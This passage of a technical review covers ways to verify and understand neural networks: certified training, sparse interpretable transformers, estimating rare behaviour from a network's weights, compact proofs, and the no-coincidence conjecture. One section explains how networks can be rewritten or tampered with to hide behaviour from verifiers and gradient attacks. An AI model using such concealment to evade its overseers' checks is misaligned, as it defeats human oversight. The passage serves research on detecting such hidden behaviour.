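The sentence classifiers come closest to that kind of concern. Their benchmark covers chatbots that must admit to being machines when asked, and medical questions that need cautious handling. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which a network with 128 hidden units then classifies. The verifier checks every point in a box around the numbers for several rephrasings of a sentence. In 662 of the 1,080 cases, the box contained a point that the network misclassified. The proofs cover only the small network, not the language model that produces the numbers, and a new rephrasing may fall outside the box.

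*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method for checking whether GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, keeps the same most likely next token when the numbers that represent the text change slightly. The changes were at most 0.002, far less than replacing a word would normally cause. The method confirmed that the token stays the same in 20 of 50 test cases. These confirmations are weaker than proofs, because the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor of 2, chosen after a smaller factor had let some wrong confirmations through.

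Establishing that a property holds for every text in a set is much harder. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that only runs the model must, in the worst case, try every text in the set, which is infeasible even for fairly short texts. A verifier that reads the weights could in principle do better, and sets with a simple structure, such as all texts that match a fixed pattern, may be easier to handle. In practice, according to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers usually give up completeness so that they can scale to large networks.

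### Training networks to be easier to analyze

Developers can train a network to be easier to analyze. In certified training, the software computes bounds on the network's output for a set of altered pictures at every training step, and adds a penalty if those bounds allow a wrong answer. This pushes the weights towards values for which quickly computed bounds are nearly exact.

Ladner and colleagues give results for six image classifiers trained this way. CIFAR-10 has ten types of object, and Tiny ImageNet has 200. "Proved" is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no allowed change to the pixels changes the classification. The last column is the share of 10,000 questions per network that α,β-CROWN could not resolve in 1,000 seconds.

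| Pictures and allowed change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

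The verifier answered 95 percent of the 60,000 questions. The networks were less accurate than good ordinary classifiers, which get more than 95 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures right. Part of that loss comes from making the networks robust, not only from making proofs easier. Training against larger changes to the pictures made the networks easier to analyze but much less accurate. Wider networks were slightly more accurate, but for the smaller changes the verifier timed out on them about twice as often. The true robustness of the wide network in the second row could be well above the 60.3 percent that the verifier proved.

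A related approach limits how fast the network's output can change with its input, across all inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* concludes that transformers lose too much accuracy this way to justify guarantees that cover only tiny changes to the input.

Another line of work trains networks to be easier for people to understand. Training a weight-sparse transformer keeps only the largest weights in each weight matrix and sets the rest to exactly zero. The limit tightens as training goes on, until most weights are zero and each unit takes input from only a few others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compared a sparse model with an ordinary one that predicts text about equally well. On a set of simple tasks, the smallest circuits it found were about 16 times smaller in the sparse model. Removing these circuits destroyed the model's ability to do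 the task, so they were necessary as well as sufficient. In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* found explanations for a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights, far more than in ordinary models.

Making a model of a given size sparser, with fewer nonzero weights, simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has both simpler circuits and better predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes this as a possible way to get models that are both capable and interpretable.

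The hardness theorems also apply to sparse networks, since the clique network of Froese and colleagues is very sparse. The improvement comes from what these models learned. Researchers have shown it for simple tasks in fairly small models, but it is still unknown whether it carries over to complicated behaviour in a model the size of a commercial chatbot.

### Networks that hide what they do

Networks can also be made harder to analyze on purpose. ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more units that can switch, which makes previously adequate bounds too loose. The difficulty of verification therefore depends on the weights and not just on the function they compute. At the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 questions in the benchmark based on ReluSplitter, while PyRAT, which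 came third overall, solved 78 percent.

Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, some programs that anyone can run are impossible to understand, so a network can in principle have behaviour that stays hidden even from someone who has its weights.

There are good reasons to doubt that ordinary training would ever produce such a network. Someone who obfuscates a program follows a precise recipe and usually relies on secret random choices. Training instead changes each weight in whatever direction reduces the error on the training data, so it favours functions that can be improved little by little. Functions that work only when nearly every part is exactly right can't be improved this way. The standard example is parity, which asks whether the number of ones among some unknown subset of the inputs is odd. Gradient-based training typically fails to learn it once the subset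 is large. Behaviour that never shows up during training also has no effect on the error, so there is no direct pressure to create it, let alone conceal it.

The readable circuits in sparse models are also weak evidence against hidden behaviour. If a sparse model predicts text as well as an ordinary one and has small circuits for a task, then the task doesn't require an unreadable network. The ordinary model may be hard to read only because its training didn't favour small circuits.

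None of this is a proof. Training doesn't penalize obscurity either, and a network could be too complicated for any practical analysis without being obfuscated in the cryptographic sense. Some researchers hope that whenever a network has a striking property, there is a short explanation for it, an idea that the no-coincidence conjecture makes precise. The argument from training also doesn't cover deliberate tampering. Someone who downloads weights from a stranger can't assume that nobody altered them after ordinary training.

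One competition benchmark gives a mild version of that situation. Its designers built networks with counterexamples that are hard to find with gradient-based attacks, the usual way to search for failures. SuperSimple, which relies on such an attack, found none of them. α,β-CROWN, which also analyzes the weights, found 45, although it gave one wrong answer. Hiding behaviour from a gradient-based attack is evidently much easier than hiding it from a verifier, at least in networks with fewer than two million weights.

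## Can reading the weights beat running the network many times?

In May 2026, researchers showed that an algorithm can estimate the average output of a wide network with random weights by reading the weights, using less arithmetic than running the network on many sampled inputs would need for the same accuracy. Nobody has a comparable method for trained networks in general.

It is #P-hard to compute exactly how often, or how strongly, a network shows a given behavior on inputs from a known distribution. Methods that read the weights are therefore compared with sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. If the output has standard deviation σ across inputs, the average of N runs is typically off by σ/√N. Getting the error down to εσ therefore takes about 1/ε² runs, which is 10,000 for ε = 0.01.

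### Three one-in-a-million conditions

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, wants to estimate how often an agent would do something catastrophic. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how knowing a network's structure could help. Suppose a second program checks the agent's outputs and raises an alarm only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds on one input in a million, and the agent's internals show that the three are independent. The alarm rate is then 10⁻⁶ · 10⁻⁶ · 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

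Seeing one alarm by sampling alone takes about 10¹⁸ runs, or 32 million years at a thousand runs per second. Someone who knows the network's structure can estimate each of the three conditions separately with about a million runs. That is three million runs in total, which take 50 minutes at the same speed.

The whole gain depends on the conditions being independent. If they tended to occur together and the true rate was one in a billion, the estimate would be a billion times too low. Three million runs would almost certainly not reveal the mistake, so the evidence for independence has to come from the weights.

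### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center conjectures that a method that reasons from a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. The statement of this matching sampling principle uses three objects:

- a network with weights θ, which turns a context c and a random input x into a number, and takes time t for one run
- an advice string π, which describes the network's structure and is at most a constant times as long as the list of weights
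- an estimator G, one program for each architecture, which receives θ, π, c and a tolerance ε and returns an estimate g(c)

Let a(c) be the network's true average output over x, and v(c) its variance. The principle states that every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an advice string π, such that for every ε:

1. G takes at most a constant times t/ε², the time of 1/ε² runs.
2. The average of (g(c) − a(c))² over random c is at most ε² times the average of v(c).
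3. G is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the structure of the network.

The second condition allows the error that sampling achieves with 1/ε² runs. The context c is needed because without it, the advice could just be the right answer. If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ answers, too many for a short string to list. The estimate only has to be good for an average c, because a particular c could encode an arbitrary program that the advice doesn't describe.

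To see what useful advice might contain, take a Boolean circuit with 100 inputs that outputs 1 on 49 percent of them, although treating its gates as independent predicts 50 percent. About 10,000 samples reveal the difference. A deductive method has to know where it comes from, and there are two simple possibilities:

- **Gates may share inputs.** The circuit (p and q) and (q and r) outputs 1 on an eighth of all inputs, but multiplying the rates of its two halves gives 1/16, because this counts q twice. The advice can list such overlaps.
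- **Perhaps only ten inputs matter**, and by luck the circuit outputs 1 on 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. The advice can name the ten inputs, and G can then run through the combinations.

If G has time for only 512 of the 1,024 combinations, it can't do much better than sampling. This is why the principle requires G only to match sampling. The center expects much larger gains on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones, but has not proved this.

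### Why "mechanistic" has no definition

Sampling satisfies the first two conditions, so the principle depends entirely on the third, which nobody has made precise. The Alignment Research Center's working rule is never to assume that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score.

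Suppose we score a million numbers and the total is −1,000. A sampler divides by a million and estimates the average as −0.001. A mechanistic estimator starts from the assumption that the scores are +1 half the time and unrelated to each other, so its first estimate is 0. Checking a number changes only that number's contribution, so the estimator divides the total by 2³⁰ and gets about −0.000001. This is closer to the true average, which is within a few hundred-thousandths of 0. The assumption that the scores are unrelated follows, in the sense needed here, from the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed.

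An estimator may still choose at random which cases to check, but it must not use those cases as evidence about the ones it didn't check. This rules out obvious cheating, but researchers can disagree about borderline methods, so the principle is a research goal rather than a statement anyone could prove or refute.

### Building the explanation during training

Advice helps only if it can be found, so the center has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights. The claim is that for every T there is an explaining algorithm E that takes at most a constant times as long as T and turns the same seed into advice that gives G the required accuracy on average over s and c.

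E is meant to follow training step by step and record each piece of structure as it appears in the weights. If E takes as much compute as T, the total compute for training doubles. Following the training also gets around obfuscation, since someone can hide how a finished network works from everyone who sees only its weights, but not from someone who watched it being trained.

G doesn't have to check that the advice is true. The Alignment Research Center accepts this because the accuracy guarantee covers whatever E produces. Verifying the advice would increase the time required by a factor as large as the number of weights, which is seven billion for Llama-2-7B.

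In the most general case, the "network" is a universal Turing machine, which treats θ as a program and runs it for at most a million steps. Under the principle, one estimator, given suitable advice, then works for every program. Any network is a program, so if the principle holds here, it holds for every network. This doesn't conflict with the time hierarchy theorem, because G always has enough time for about 1/ε² full runs. In a variant without advice, c is a random program and G must find its structure unaided. As ε shrinks, G's estimates must approach the right answer for every program.

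By late 2025 the center had algorithms that matched sampling on several random problems, including estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random formula and the permanent of a matrix of random +1s and −1s. Computing either quantity exactly is #P-hard in the worst case, so the algorithms benefit from random instances as well as from being allowed some error.

### An average without a single run

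Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons with n inputs, L hidden layers of n units and n outputs. The weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 2/n. Their algorithm takes the weights of one network and estimates its average output over standard normal inputs.

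With one hidden layer the calculation is short. In Bollig's second toy network, unit B computes the weighted sum −0.1x + 1.13y. If x and y are standard normal, this sum is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.134. For such a sum, max(0, z) averages the standard deviation divided by √(2π), which is 0.453. In the same way, A averages 0.154 and C averages 0.581. The output therefore averages

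0.24 · 0.154 + 0.84 · 0.453 + 0.97 · 0.581 + 0.07 = 1.05.

Sampling would need about 6,500 runs to bring the typical error down to 0.01.

A second hidden layer makes this harder. The outputs of A, B and C are never negative, so they aren't normally distributed, and they depend on one another because they share inputs. Wu and colleagues keep track of these complications with cumulants, numbers that describe a joint distribution in increasing detail:

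- First-order cumulants are the means.
- Second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances.
- A third-order cumulant is the average product of three quantities' deviations from their means, so it picks up three-way dependence.
- Higher orders measure dependence among more quantities, after subtracting what lower orders already explain.

Every cumulant of order three or higher is 0 for a normal distribution, so these cumulants measure how far a distribution is from normal.

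### Passing cumulants through the layers

The algorithm, called cumulant propagation, chooses a highest order K and works through the network:

1. At the input, every mean is 0, every variance is 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
2. At each weight matrix, it combines cumulants linearly. The covariance of two weighted sums, for example, adds up the covariances of all pairs of inputs, each multiplied by the two weights involved.
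3. At each layer of ReLU units, it replaces max(0, z) with the polynomial that fits best where z usually falls. A formula then gives the cumulants of the outputs.
4. After the last layer, it returns the means.

For step 3, suppose two weighted sums have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance ρ. After the ReLU units, their covariance is ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) plus smaller terms. For ρ = 0.1, the first two terms give 0.0258, which is correct to four decimal places.

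The same shortcut fails for a unit's variance, which is its covariance with itself, so ρ is 1. The two terms give 0.330 instead of 0.341. This error doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, whereas covariances between different units do, typically in proportion to 1/√n. Wu and colleagues therefore treat cumulants that repeat a unit separately and more accurately. If K is odd, they also track one number that summarizes the next order. When they left out both corrections, the error no longer fell as the width grew.

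By a rough count, the method can beat sampling because it gives a smaller error for the same amount of computation. With K = 2, the algorithm updates an n-by-n table of covariances, which takes about n³ multiplications per layer, as many as running n inputs through the network. Sampling n inputs gives a squared error of about 1/n, while the covariances give about 1/n². For a width of n = 256, ignoring constant factors, these errors are 1/256 and 1/65,536. For higher K, the squared error is about 1/nᴷ.

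### The theorem and its conditions

For a squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n less. The theorem has several conditions:

- The number of layers is fixed while the width grows.
- The activation functions are polynomials. Wu and colleagues believe that the proof extends to others, including ReLU.
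- ε² is at most a constant times 1/n², but no smaller than some fixed power of 1/n. Without the upper limit, they proved a time of n²/ε², which only matches sampling.
- The error is an average over random weights, so it may be larger for some networks.

The speed-up comes from storing the cumulants of order 3 and above in a compressed form, which saves a factor of n without changing the result.

The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. Wu and colleagues estimated the true averages from 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) samples. The table shows the results of the compressed algorithms at width 256, for the same number of arithmetic operations.

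| Hidden layers | Squared error compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | Roughly 10 to 100 times smaller, and over 100 times smaller at some budgets |
| 8 | Larger than for sampling once K reaches 4 |

With four hidden layers, the advantage held across budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. Spreading the sampled inputs evenly instead of drawing them independently improved on ordinary sampling only by a factor of 1 to 10. Results for GELU and tanh activations were similar to those for ReLU.

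Operation counts make the method look faster than it is, however. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because a small share of their operations runs slowly on current hardware. Better software could fix this. Depth is a more basic limit. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where the constant depends on K, so a deeper network would have to be wider to reach the same accuracy. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling when the number of layers keeps growing, or when the width stays fixed and ε approaches 0.

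### Why trained weights are different

All these results are about untrained networks. Discarding high-order cumulants works for random weights because those cumulants are small, but training can make a specific one large. Take 20 values, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, where the last is the product of the other 19, which are independent. Any 19 of the 20 are independent, so the lowest-order cumulant that reflects the dependence has order 20. For a layer of 256 units, a table of all cumulants of that order would have 256²⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, entries.

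The Alignment Research Center hopes to solve this with advice that identifies the few high-order cumulants that matter and is updated after every training step. Since every network starts out random, random networks would be the base case of an argument by induction, and the update would be the inductive step. One idea is for the advice to describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. The center sees a problem with the simplest version of this idea. A network might start by scrambling its weights with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and the structure that matters would then be in the scrambled numbers.

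The center has worked out part of one trained case, a network with a single, very wide hidden layer, random first-layer weights and trained second-layer weights. Within its length limit, the advice can include tables that let us write the average output as an infinite sum. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. In 2025, the center was still looking for an efficient method for layers that are large but not enormous.

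In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later account, Mike Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem that involves describing a network's structure and using the description. He adds that continued failure on simple examples would be a "huge red flag".

Training could use these mechanistic estimates, because they change smoothly with the weights. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 this way to imitate a random network of width 16, without sampling any inputs. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only for random weights.

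In June 2026 the Alignment Research Center opened a contest to improve on the first step. Contestants receive the weights of a random network and predict the average activity of every unit, using a limited amount of computation. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that the center's own methods break down as networks get deeper, and that entries may use sampling. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with the center, calls the same task for trained networks "remarkably hard".

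### Rare behaviour

Sampling is weakest when the behaviour is rare, so methods that read the weights have the most to gain there. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU layer of their networks with units that output 1 if their weighted sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. They then estimated how often each unit outputs 1, allowing as much arithmetic as 5,695 sampled runs. For probabilities below about 1 in 5,695, sampling does worse than always guessing zero. Cumulant propagation was off by less than 30 percent for probabilities 100 times lower than that, and it remained better than every alternative they tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower.

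For trained language models, the evidence so far favors running the network over reading its weights. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* tests methods for estimating how often a transformer picks a given token as its most likely next one, using models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random texts, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or unrelated English words, and the true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use about 65,000 model runs, so ordinary sampling would usually give an estimate of zero.

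The researchers compared two approaches. One, importance sampling, runs the model on inputs that make the behaviour more likely, then weights each run to correct for this. Suppose a model outputs the token only if two particular words appear in two particular places, each independently with probability 1/1,000, so the true rate is one in a million. If we raise both probabilities to ½, a quarter of the runs show the behaviour. Each of these runs gets a weight of (0.001/0.5)² = 0.000004, and a quarter of that is one in a million. In the tests, the researchers used the model's gradients to choose which tokens to favour.

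Activation extrapolation instead fits a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would produce the token. The better of two versions splits the activity just before the output into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Combining every first part with every second part then turns 65,000 samples into about four billion artificial ones.

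Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by activation extrapolation, whose simplest form was barely better than always giving the same answer. The models were small, the tokens in the texts were independent of one another, and the behaviour was a single token, which a filter could block. Still, on trained networks, well-chosen runs have beaten an analysis of internal activity.

Importance sampling can't work if nobody can find an input that causes the behaviour. Suppose a network computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular output is infeasible, but anyone who recognizes the function can treat its outputs as random and estimate the probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶.

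### Proofs that use what people understand

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues asked whether understanding a network reduces the computation needed to prove something about its average performance, rather than only estimate it. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can run a network on all of them, which proves its exact accuracy. The average accuracy across the networks was about 99.9 percent.

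The models use a simple mechanism in which attention gives most of its weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. Gross and colleagues used this to write 102 alternative proof strategies, which are programs that read the weights and return a guaranteed minimum accuracy. One considers the 262,144 combinations of three numbers instead of all combinations of four, and proves an accuracy of about 95 percent. For the same models, strategies that take less computation prove about 82 percent, and the shortest only about 30 percent. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism and gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, a more faithful description of the mechanism gave a better guarantee.

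The guarantees weaken because no trained network follows its mechanism exactly. A short proof can't include a calculation of every small deviation, so it has to use a worst-case bound for each one. If 100 deviations are each +0.1 or −0.1, the bound on their total is 10, though with random signs they typically add up to about 1 in magnitude. Gross and colleagues identified the accumulation of such errors as the main obstacle to compact proofs for larger models.

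A later paper, *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, by Wilson Wu, Gross and others, applied the method to networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. The 120 rearrangements form 14,400 pairs. The proof ran three times as fast as checking every pair and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. Explanations from earlier research had seemed convincing but gave no useful guarantee. Compact proofs are therefore a strict test of an explanation, even when it is practical to check every input.

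### Does every striking property have an explanation?

Mechanistic estimates avoid accumulating worst-case errors by assuming that the leftover terms don't combine to skew the result. When they do, the estimate is wrong unless the advice explains how. The center's research therefore depends on the belief that whenever the terms combine this way, there is a reason that someone could write down.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed an informal version of this belief, called the no-coincidence principle. It states that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, mathematicians would expect an explanation if the digit 3 made up 11 percent of the digits of π instead of 10 percent. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, whose gates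 can all run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs.

The circuits have 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The surprising property P is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 20, about 10¹² inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random function, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of producing an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so we would expect about a million such inputs. The probability that there are none is about e^(−2ⁿ), or one in 10^455,000.

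Some circuits do have the property, and for good reason. A circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones. The conjecture is that a fast checking program V exists such that:

- if a circuit has property P, some advice string of polynomial length makes V accept the circuit
- for 99 percent of random circuits, no advice string makes V accept

An accepted string works like an explanation of why the circuit might have the property. It is weaker than a proof, since V may also accept some circuits that lack the property.

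If the 99 percent were 100 percent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists reject. For any formula, one can build a circuit that leaves its input unchanged if the first n bits satisfy the formula, and otherwise flips the last n bits. This circuit has property P exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula, so an error-free checker would provide short proofs of unsatisfiability for all unsatisfiable formulas. The conjecture requires only a checker that detects some structure that random circuits lack.

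### Objections to the conjecture

There are many possible circuits, but far too few to expect that even one has the property by luck. In the random circuits that the center describes, n = 20 means 400 layers of 20 gates, which gives about 10^70,000 possible circuits. The odds that any one of them has the property by luck are one in 10^455,000. This calculation assumes that a typical circuit behaves like a random function, which researchers have partly proved.

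The objection that a reason may exist but be too long to write down is harder to answer, because the counting argument doesn't limit the length of an explanation. Here the center relies on the intuition that an object can't contain much more structure than its size allows.

The formulation could also fail for uninteresting reasons. An earlier version used the property that a circuit always outputs 1. A checker could test for that without any advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs, and many deep random circuits are constant anyway. The center chose reversible circuits to avoid both problems and is willing to revise the statement again if someone finds another loophole.

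Mathematicians may never settle the conjecture. If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, because every circuit with the property then has a short proof of it. A refutation would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP and P ≠ NP. The center also suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove the conjecture, since nobody can strictly rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. According to *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the center formulated the conjecture in 2023 and has not worked on it directly for some time, although the center's confidence in its research depends partly on it.

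Even if the conjecture is true, it only implies that an explanation exists. For an obfuscated network, the explanation could be the original program together with the random choices used to obfuscate it. That explanation may be short and easy to check but infeasible to find from the weights.

### A version for neural networks

Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks, so Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for random networks that could replace the circuits. Such a network should give nearly independent outputs on different inputs, so that a pattern across many inputs would be unlikely to arise by chance.

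They showed that this depends on the activation function. Suppose the weighted sums for two inputs have correlation k in one layer. With suitably scaled random weights and wide layers, the correlation in the next layer is a fixed function of k. For ReLU units, the correlation between two unrelated inputs rises from 0 to 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 over three layers and approaches 1 with depth, so a deep random ReLU network treats all inputs almost alike. If we subtract 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40 from every unit's output, a correlation of 0.5 instead falls to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29 over three layers and approaches 0 with depth.

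The subtraction works because it makes the unit's average output 0 when its weighted sum is standard normal. Dunbar and Aaronson proved that correlations shrink to 0 with depth exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has this zero average. Their proof uses an approximation for wide networks that ignores small corrections. Tanh meets both conditions, while ReLU and GELU meet them only after a shift.

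They then stated a no-coincidence conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and depth proportional to log n. The surprising property is that no input of +1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative.

As written, this property is too common among random networks. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and each gives an all-negative output with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so on average one input does. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37 percent of random networks have no input that gives an all-negative output. The checker would have to accept all of these, so it could not also reject 99 percent of random networks. The property would be rare enough if it instead said that no input makes the first n/2 outputs all negative, because about 2^(n/2) inputs would be expected to do so in a random network.

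Dunbar and Aaronson point out another weakness. The outputs of random reversible circuits are independent except for exponentially small effects, but for neural networks of practical width, their theorem guarantees only that these effects are polynomially small. Closing this gap may take exponentially wide layers. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true, but write that if it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common and we should expect to find some inside AI models.
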